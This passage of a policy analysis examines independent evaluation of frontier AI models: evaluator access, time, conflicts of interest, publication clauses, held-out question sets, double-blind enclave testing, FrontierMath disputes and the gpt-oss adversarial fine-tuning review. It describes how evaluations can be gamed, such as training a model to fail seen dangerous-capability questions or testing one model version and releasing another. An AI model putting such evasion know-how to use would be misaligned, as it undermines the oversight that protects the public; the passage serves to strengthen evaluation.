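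Outsiders can also test a public model without an invitation, but this is risky. Leading developers' terms of service prohibit many kinds of safety research, and researchers who break them could lose their accounts or face legal action, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research. This would make outsiders less dependent on invitations, but only after a model is released.

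### Time

Charnock and colleagues found that the time evaluators get before a release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. They used published evaluation reports and earlier research rather than surveying developers, so the range doesn't show how common each period is. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In practice, METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its standard set of tasks.

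Taxpayers fund the British institute, so it doesn't need fees from Anthropic, but it still had less than a week. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also tests models under voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, as Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out. Public funding means a government institute doesn't depend on developers for payment, but without legal powers it still has most of the other problems.

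Giving evaluators more time also burdens the developer, because its staff have to support them and a long test can delay a release. One way to avoid this is to schedule tests independently of releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically, so evaluators don't have to finish by a launch date. That works well for the risk METR was studying, that AI agents inside a company act against it. It works less well for biological misuse, since a developer could release a more capable model between two rounds.

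### Choice of scope

Developers can also decide what outsiders look at. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants to guide assessors' work. OpenAI's embedded pilots focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, not on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

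The assessors in the pilots have varying amounts of freedom. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only on one training run that OpenAI selected. Goodfire, which studies models' internals, produces its work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes all four choices but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. Such work can make a model safer, but it shouldn't count as a check on the company.

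Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and then partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, Kalkar and colleagues report. In October the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad similarly questioned whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight (*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, 2026). That doubt is fair whenever the developer picks the evaluator. The Forum's conditions would also exclude an evaluator that has other significant business with the developer, and a large consultancy that sells AI services might find that condition hard to meet.

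SecureBio has a rule that it decides the methods of its assessments. This protects an evaluator from a developer that wants weaker prompts or easier questions, but it doesn't help if the developer never asks anyone to examine the most worrying ability. The Forum's answer is for each developer to bring in several organisations across a range of priority risks, but its letter doesn't specify who sets the priorities.

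### Staff ties

One item on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman points out that this misses people who left a developer last month, recently consulted for one, or have a job offer from one. Medical and scientific journals routinely ask about recent competing interests. PNAS, for example, treats those from the previous 48 months as relevant.

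The gap has already mattered in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. But disclosure is a weak remedy for a job negotiation, because readers can't tell how it affected the work, and the evaluator could have stepped aside instead.

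Ownership creates similar problems. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. According to an account in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator has an unusual reason to impress a client that might buy it.

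Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. The pilot protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also have a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI must approve each participating staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Security screening is reasonable for people who will see a company's secrets, but the power of approval also lets a developer turn away a persistent critic. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done so.

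### The right to publish

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers may use their results for non-commercial research if they first submit the work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit the review to those grounds. Its wording would allow OpenAI to refuse approval because a finding was embarrassing.

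Another clause strengthens OpenAI's position by treating the testers' own work product and the terms of the contract as OpenAI's confidential information. A further excerpt exempts non-commercial research on models that the public can already use and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, but neither exception helps a tester who wants to warn people before a release.

In practice OpenAI has approved detailed reports. METR author Lucas Sato listed what METR removed from its GPT-5 report, including details of an assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. This is reassuring about GPT-5, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, because it did not reach that conclusion about GPT-5.

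The newer agreements and evaluators' own rules give the developer less control:

| Arrangement | What the developer can do | Limits on that power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | Approve or refuse publication | None in the clause itself |
| METR's risk report, 2026 | Approve which non-public evidence appears | No editorial control |
| Transluce's pilot with OpenAI, November 2026 | Request redactions; bar results on internal-only models | Transluce can say if restrictions affected its conclusions |
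| Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI, November 2026 | Request redactions; decline to confirm what employees said | No redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| SecureBio's own rules | Identify confidential business information | No redaction to hide unfavourable results |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter, September 2026 | Request redactions for a limited time | Only for intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security or public safety |

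OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors are better than the ones it published a year earlier. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain publicly the limits of its work essential to the agreement. If OpenAI removes the evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can at least tell readers so. But these terms are for pilots on alignment and monitoring, while the 2025 excerpts came from contracts for testing models before release, so a team testing a new model for biological risk might not get the same terms.

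Two restrictions in the pilots could hide important findings. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it can give them to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply even if an employee said that the team had skipped a stronger test. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which would at least prompt questions.

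OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is clearly reasonable when assessors find a way to break a model's safeguards, because publishing it early would help attackers. It is less reasonable when they find that the developer tested its model badly, because the delay then protects only the developer.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

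The best evidence on whether such dependence distorts results comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied the audits with the state's environmental regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required certain plants to have private auditors measure their air and water pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

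The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in several ways at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. They also sent separate technical teams to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, they paid auditors partly according to how well their readings matched the back-checks. The other plants kept the old system.

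Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest auditors.

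The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of being penalized once the regulator had accurate readings.

The Gujarat experiment shows how badly a market can work when companies hire their own inspectors, even though each auditor was formally independent. It would be a mistake to apply the 80% figure to AI, because the auditors were reporting false numbers and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. A compromised AI evaluation would more likely involve a team that accepted a short deadline, left out a difficult test or wrote a gentle conclusion.

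The researchers changed everything together, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Back-checking may be especially important, and it is harder in AI. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and get roughly the true answer, but repeating a weak biology test will give the same low score because the test still fails to elicit what the model can do. A proper back-check would need a team with more time and stronger methods, working on the same version of the model.

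Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, which made the cluster of readings below the limit easy to see. There are only a few leading AI developers, so a regulator could see the same pattern for years without knowing whether it was chance.

### A common fund for AI assessments

Like Kalkar and colleagues, Koivula and Tlaie want a common fund to choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a company spending $19–100 billion, this comes to about $10–50 million, similar to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel.

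The amount is small enough that cost alone is a poor reason to refuse. But Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum start the fund with initial money from its founding members, the same companies that the assessors would examine. The separate administrator reduces this conflict of interest, as long as the companies can't replace it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) instead proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees, and assign them to developers. This is closer to the Gujarat system, because a neutral party would choose the auditor. The fees would be optional, though, so a developer that disliked its last audit might stop paying. The paper also raises the concern that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. A federal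 clearinghouse would therefore need to be independent of politicians as well as developers.

Neither proposal makes random back-checks like Gujarat's a central feature. Brundage and colleagues come closer with their plan for an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could take away an auditor's accreditation. The non-profit would be more likely to catch weak work if it also repeated some evaluations.

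A fund would handle paying and choosing the assessor, but it couldn't make a developer provide a helpful-only model or allow three weeks of testing. The law required plants in Gujarat to submit to audits, but where access is voluntary, a developer can accept an assessor it didn't choose and then give that assessor very little access or time.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Even a completely independent evaluator could make no difference. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of what happened after outside evaluations. Its researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that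 might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case led to binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a response counted only if it was a specific change, such as a new safeguard, that the company documented publicly and credited to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a problem would count as having done nothing, and developers have good reasons to be quiet about some security fixes. The figure is better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether their work has any effect than that companies ignore it.

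Developers can solve that problem when they want to. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it estimated the worst an attacker could do by retraining the model itself, and it asked outsiders to review the work. It changed some of its methods in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others. Requiring developers to answer each serious finding this way would add little work. If a finding could help attackers, the developer could send its answer to a regulator or its own board.

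### Whether independence costs skill

OpenAI had outside evaluators review its work on gpt-oss rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise for large-scale retraining. This was a fair reason in that case, but it is also convenient for a developer, because the developer then does any task that outsiders can't. Money can fix part of the shortage by paying for more computing power.

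The shortage of people is harder to fix. Those who know most about eliciting frontier models' capabilities have often worked for a developer recently and may still own its shares. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees usually can't sell their equity for some time. An evaluator that refused to hire such people would be more independent but might miss more. If evaluators used PNAS's 48-month period to exclude people, then in December 2026 they would rule out nearly everyone who had worked at a leading developer since ChatGPT launched.

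PNAS, however, uses the period for disclosure, and an evaluator loses no skill by disclosing a past job. Stricter rules can then apply to the ties that matter most, such as shares in the developer or a pending job offer. Random assignment also sacrifices less skill than it may seem to, if a fund chooses only among teams qualified in the subject. Even if only three teams were qualified in biology, the developer could no longer pick the most lenient one.

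A rule that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use when writing treatment guidelines would also suit former employees of AI developers well. A panel member with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Someone who had just left OpenAI could likewise show an outside team how to draw out more of the model's capabilities, and leave colleagues to decide whether the score was low enough.

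## What held-out evaluation suites can and cannot protect

An independent evaluator can compromise its own test by running it, because the model usually sits on the developer's servers and the developer can read any questions sent there. Evaluators try to limit this exposure by keeping a held-out set that the developer never sees.

### Writing, running and retiring the tasks

In the invented biology evaluation, the virologists might write 250 questions instead of 200. The evaluator picks 50 at random to hold out and lets the developer work with the other 200. The choice has to be random so that the two groups are about equally hard, because the evaluator will later compare scores on them.

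The evaluator stores the 50 questions on its own machines and adds a canary string, a unique run of characters, to each file. If the string turns up on a website or a model can recite it, the file has leaked. Canary strings catch accidental leaks, but a developer that wanted to train on the questions could delete the string first.

Test tasks are hardest to keep secret while they are being run. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the developer could watch everything evaluators do on its servers. Some developers offer to keep no logs, but an evaluator may have no way to check. For this reason, the ARC-AGI team tested OpenAI's o3 only on the reasoning benchmark's "semi-private" set and kept the fully private one in reserve. The EU's Code of Practice bars developers from storing inputs from external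 tests without permission, but an evaluator might never notice a breach.

When a model's weights are public, the evaluator can run the model itself, so it doesn't need to send the developer any questions. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 this way on cloud machines.

The evaluator then has to decide how much to report. SecureBio gives developers only overall scores on its held-out tasks, so that they can't pick out particular tasks and train for them. It also runs private tasks for developers that it doesn't hold out, but withholds the solutions. SecureBio forbids developers to train on any part of its evaluations, and it regularly compares scores on held-out and other tasks for signs that something has gone wrong.

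Finally, the evaluator has to retire questions. A question that has passed through OpenAI's interface is no longer secret from OpenAI, though it may still be secret from Google. The evaluator can move that question to the shared group and replace it with a new one. The evaluator should also drop questions that have leaked publicly or that every model now answers correctly.

### Hiding the questions and the model from each other

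A newer method lets an evaluator test a private model without showing the developer its questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

1. One side rents a computer with a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it.
2. The enclave sends both sides a signed fingerprint of its software, which each side checks against the software it agreed to.
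3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. Either can first share a dummy version so that the other can write compatible code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It can hide trade secrets in its own code if the software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should get it.

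Google announced a pilot of double-blind AI evaluations on 27 August 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) call it the first of its kind for a proprietary frontier-class model. The auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate benchmark prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts covered hazards including weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

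The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against them, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer. A Google service verified the enclave's signature, and AVERI couldn't inspect everything because some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose all of this. Using another company's cloud would remove part of the problem. The method also has to work for models too large for the single processor used in the pilot. Encryption adds less than 5% to computing costs, which is a smaller obstacle than the effort required for legal agreements and code review.

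A neutral host could instead hold both the questions and the model. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside organisations supply unpublished data, developers volunteer models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores (NIST, 2026). According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first three tests cover the control of tiny electronic devices called quantum dots (641 trials), human genetic variants (10,000 trials) and emergencies shown in images (3,000 trials).

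None of these is a dangerous capability evaluation, and the programme launched with results from a single model. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. It protects what it receives as "controlled unclassified information", so a test that drew on classified knowledge of weapons would need stricter handling. Separately, CAISI has agreed to research confidential testing with OpenMined, the non-profit whose software Google used in its pilot.

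### Training a model to fail the test

A developer that has seen the questions in a dangerous capability evaluation could train its model to get them wrong or refuse them, whereas on an ordinary benchmark it could train the model to answer them. The dangerous capability score would fall, but the model might still help a novice whose failed experiment wasn't among the 200 in the evaluation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this as a reason to keep evaluation content secret from developers.

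Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal. Some of the company's cars contained software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer might not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when outsiders are testing its model and controls the system they are using.

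An honest attempt at "unlearning", or removing dangerous knowledge from a model, can also produce a misleadingly low score. *EvoMU* (2026) used the questions from WMDP-Bio, a public biosecurity test, as the material for the model to forget, then counted a lower score on the same test as success. That may be a reasonable way to compare research methods, but the lower score is weak evidence that a model has lost the underlying ability. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) recommends testing the ability on held-out tasks that don't reuse the forgotten material.

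So a lower score after such training isn't in itself a sign of bad faith. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats suppressing a capability as a legitimate defence, ideally one so thorough that restoring the capability would take about as much effort as creating it from scratch. Held-out tasks can test whether the suppression extends beyond the training questions, but not how easily someone could reverse it.

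*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that the best of eight unlearning methods scored 0.96, where 1 means the model guesses randomly on WMDP-Bio and loses no other abilities. The researchers then modified the models further to see how much of the biology knowledge came back. A model whose knowledge of the whole subject was suppressed would do badly on both shared and held-out questions, so an evaluator would need this kind of further training to find what remained.

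### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over held-out tasks concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which developers want high scores. The research organisation Epoch AI launched it on 8 November 2024 with hundreds of unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that none of the six leading models Epoch AI tested solved more than 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%.

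Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. According to Fortune (2025), a contractor then complained online that the company had not told contributing mathematicians about the funding, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

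Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role. It asked before the November launch but didn't receive permission until shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch hadn't done so consistently.

Besiroglu had said that an "unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set" allowed Epoch to verify results independently. But according to Epoch's clarification, it was still finalising that set of 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. Epoch therefore couldn't yet use the set to check o3's score. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems.

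Withholding only the solutions protects a mathematics benchmark fairly well, because developers can't easily teach a model answers they don't have. It would give a dangerous capability evaluation almost no protection, since developers can train a model to refuse a question without knowing the answer themselves.

Epoch later withheld more of the FrontierMath benchmark from OpenAI. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4 in 2026, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and solutions to 237 of them. In the hardest tier, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It had never received the other 20. Epoch has since revised the benchmark, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of it.

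### Errors in 42% of the problems

At launch, Epoch had a random sample of the problems reviewed a second time and estimated that about 1 in 20 contained errors. In May 2026, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). On 12 June, it released a new version with 135 of the original 350 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% in total. That left 338 problems, of which 12 are public (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

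Expert mathematicians wrote the problems and other experts reviewed them, but few people could look at them afterwards. On a public test, anyone who finds a correct answer marked wrong can complain. But secrecy can't fully explain why the errors survived, because OpenAI had most of the solutions for more than a year. Evidently, letting the developer see the tasks doesn't reliably get them fixed.

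Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting the errors raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. On a dangerous capability evaluation, errors that lower scores would make models look safer than they are. If a third of the answer keys in the biology evaluation were wrong, a model that could answer 60% of the questions correctly would score about 40%, well below a threshold fixed in advance at 50%. The harm would be smaller if the threshold were the average score of virologists who had answered the same questions, because the wrong keys would lower their scores too.

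An evaluator can have a second group of experts check the questions under a confidentiality agreement. It can also look for questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key. AI-assisted review helps, but sending secret questions to a commercial model reveals them to its developer. Running an open model on the evaluator's own machines would be safer.

### Reading a gap between shared and held-out scores

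FrontierMath also shows how hard it is to interpret a gap between the two kinds of task. These scores predate the June corrections:

| Model and problems | Score on shared problems | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, hardest tier | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, hardest tier | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, other tiers | 52% | 42% |

In the first two rows, the model did much worse on the problems that OpenAI had than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded that the GPT-5.2 Pro result was no evidence of over-fitting, meaning training too closely to the test. That is the right conclusion for mathematics, where a developer would cheat to raise its score. On a dangerous capability evaluation, the same pattern would look as though the model had been trained to fail the questions its developer had seen.

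The most likely explanation is that the 20 held-out problems were easier or had fewer errors. An evaluator could check this by running other developers' models on both the held-out problems and the rest. If models from Anthropic and Google also did better on the 20, those problems would be easier. If only OpenAI's models did, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should make this comparison routinely, since they usually test several developers' models anyway.

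Comparing a model's scores on two different tests is riskier still. DeepSeek V4 came close to Claude Opus 4.6 on a public software benchmark (74% against 79%) but fell well behind on a secret one that CAISI had built (44% against 60%). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored about the same as DeepSeek on both (73% and 41%), so the secret test may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. DeepSeek's larger shortfall on the secret test therefore doesn't establish that it had trained for the public one.

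Even when the evaluator splits the tasks at random, a small held-out set can detect only a large gap between shared and held-out scores. Suppose a model scores 45% on the 200 shared biology questions and 60% on the 50 held-out ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50), or about 7.8 percentage points. The 15-point gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is 1.96 standard errors, or 15.2 points here.

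A one-sided test, which checks only for suspiciously low shared scores, would flag this gap. It would also flag about 1 in 20 models that nobody had tampered with.

Adding two or three held-out questions would make a measured gap of 15 points significant. But measured gaps vary by chance, so the evaluator would still miss a true gap of 15 points about half the time. The table shows how many held-out questions the evaluator would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap with the usual test, if the model scores 45% on 200 shared questions.

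| True gap | Held-out questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 60 |
| 15 points | about 150 |
| 10 points | nearly 7,000 |
| 5 points | no number is enough |

The last two rows look so bad because the 200 shared questions are a small sample, and adding held-out questions doesn't make the shared score more precise. If the two groups were the same size, about 390 questions in each would be enough to detect a 10-point gap. Real tests are often smaller. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions in total, and its test of very rare biological knowledge has 96.

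Running the same questions many times doesn't solve this. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the virology test, with a margin of 0.3 points. A margin that small probably reflects only the variation between repeated runs. Chance in the selection of the test's 322 questions could add a standard error of up to 2.8 points.

A regulator can base its decision on the held-out score alone, without proving that the developer trained its model to fail. If the developer has to show that its model is clearly below 50%, it fails to do so when the model scores 60% on 50 secret questions, whatever caused the gap between the shared and held-out scores.

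This rule would also give honest developers a reason to want a larger held-out set. With 50 questions, a model has to score 36% or less to be clearly below 50%, and a model whose true accuracy is 40% would do so only about a third of the time. With 200 questions, the cutoff rises to 43%, and the same model would pass more than 80% of the time.

### What secrecy can't fix

Good held-out questions are expensive to replace. If a developer released a model every two months and an evaluator used 150 new questions for each, the evaluator would need 900 questions a year. It could reuse them with other developers, but only if no questions had leaked. Questions on rare knowledge are the hardest to replace because only a handful of specialists can write them. An evaluator that can't afford new questions will reuse old ones, and the set will gradually become less secret.

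In mathematics, publishing tasks that nobody has solved partly avoids this drawback. Epoch AI has built a test from 68 conjectures, with software to check any proof. Developers couldn't copy the answers because none existed. But a developer could still train a model to fail public tasks, so this approach wouldn't protect a dangerous capability evaluation.

A secret question can also have an answer that is already public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of FrontierMath's hardest problems, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author hadn't known about and that let the model skip much of the work. In a biology evaluation, a success like this should still count if a novice could use the model to find the same paper.

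A held-out set also can't stop a developer from submitting one version of a model for testing and releasing another, a risk that Bucknall and colleagues warn about. They suggest giving each version a unique identifier, which needn't reveal anything about how the model works. Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the safeguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol intended for release refused a task about evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders, while the helpful-only version set a record on it. If SecureBio had tested only the safeguarded version, keeping the questions secret would not have revealed that ability.

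Weak elicitation affects shared and held-out questions equally. If the search tool is broken, the model might score 35% on both, and the agreement would look reassuring. Keeping questions secret also doesn't correct a threshold that is too high or a threat model that describes the wrong attacker.

Secrecy can make elicitation worse, because a developer can't give specific advice about a test it hasn't seen. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their models, but argue that evaluators could get many of the same benefits from deeper access and better information. The evaluators would still spend some time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

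## Third-party elicitation and other ways to divide the work

A developer can spare outside evaluators much of that rediscovery by giving them general advice about its model, without seeing their questions. It can also do the elicitation itself and let outsiders check the method, hand the whole job to outsiders, let them watch from inside the company, or compete against them.

### Advice from the developer

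OpenAI advises evaluators to choose their setup based on what they want to claim. To find the most a model can do, they should use the best tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably assemble. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. OpenAI suggests the open-source version of Codex as a harness that could run every company's models. To test safeguards, evaluators should build the strongest attack possible within the assumed attacker's budget.

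Codex is therefore the starting point for one kind of test and can be the entire setup for another. An evaluator who runs only Codex can compare models fairly, but someone else may quote the score, which is only a lower bound, as the limit of what the model can do. OpenAI says the ideal would be a special harness for each task and model, but considers this impractical for now.

Lack of time has the same effect. A team with only three days, as Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra, will have only the baseline to report if it spends two of them getting Codex to run properly. Evaluators could show how much their results depend on time by publishing their best score at several points in the work. If the model in the invented biology evaluation scored 35% with Codex, 44% after five more days and 52% after ten, readers would see that the first score was not the most the model could achieve.

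The developer might also have a better harness than the one it recommends. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A developer could go further and attest that none of its staff had scored higher with any other setup. This would be useful only if staff had tried to get a higher score, but it would not reveal trade secrets, and a knowingly false statement could break California's law against misleading statements on catastrophic risk.

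### Outsiders review the developer's work

OpenAI did the elicitation itself for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released on 5 August 2025.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to retrain the larger gpt-oss model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had skilled engineers, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, until it almost never refused. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles.

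The retrained model was slightly weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its High capability threshold. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and trailed it on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, it roughly equalled o3 and scored about 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival. In hacking, it scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level puzzles and zero on simulated networks without hints.

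The elicitation in the biology half of this study is impressive, since few outsiders could have matched OpenAI's training methods. The hacking half is less convincing. Training barely helped, other techniques added at most four points, and Wallace and colleagues used only a basic harness. They acknowledge that other researchers had done better with systems in which one agent delegates work to others. XBOW later used such a system to get much stronger hacking performance from GPT-5.

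METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They saw an early draft, details of the training data and harnesses, and results from an earlier trial on another model. They also had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones. For instance, it added training data on faulty protocols, separated refusals from wrong answers, and built a new test from 52 laboratory protocols that were not available online.

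It also explained why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| Use a stronger harness, which picks the best of several attempts, on every test | It had partly tried this and expected little further gain |
| Stop counting ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in published protocols, towards the High threshold | The test was imperfect, but dropping it would leave a major gap |
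| Measure how far open models could fill in where closed models refuse | Closed models rarely refused on these tests anyway |

ProtocolQA was more important than it looks because, according to METR (2025), it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. A model could apparently beat the experts on the other three and still count as below High. The new test partly answers this worry, because o3 fell short of the experts on it too.

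METR also asked OpenAI what a model would have to score to count as High. OpenAI first described a "holistic process", then said it had registered internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. The choice of baseline can easily determine the result. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model that OpenAI compared beat 63%, the score of a biologist at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the score the experts would get by giving their most common answer to each question. OpenAI published both baselines, but readers can't tell whether these models passed without knowing which one counts.

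The reviewers could do little about this. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether the thresholds were justified or whether it should release the model. METR also needed OpenAI's approval for what it published. In discussing the thresholds, METR had compared the final paper with the earlier draft, and OpenAI asked it to remove the comparison because drafts were confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

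So the review improved the elicitation but did not make the threshold any clearer. It was also cheap, since the reviewers needed no computing power of their own. But when OpenAI declined to use a stronger harness on every test, the reviewers could not try it themselves before the release.

Reviewers had more information for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had redacted from the public report, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. The equivalent for elicitation would be a list of every setup the developer tried and the score from each.

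### Outsiders do all the elicitation

Outsiders with full access can build a stronger harness and test the model with it. The developer supplies a helpful-only model and permission to retrain it, and the outsiders write the prompts, choose the training examples and report the score.

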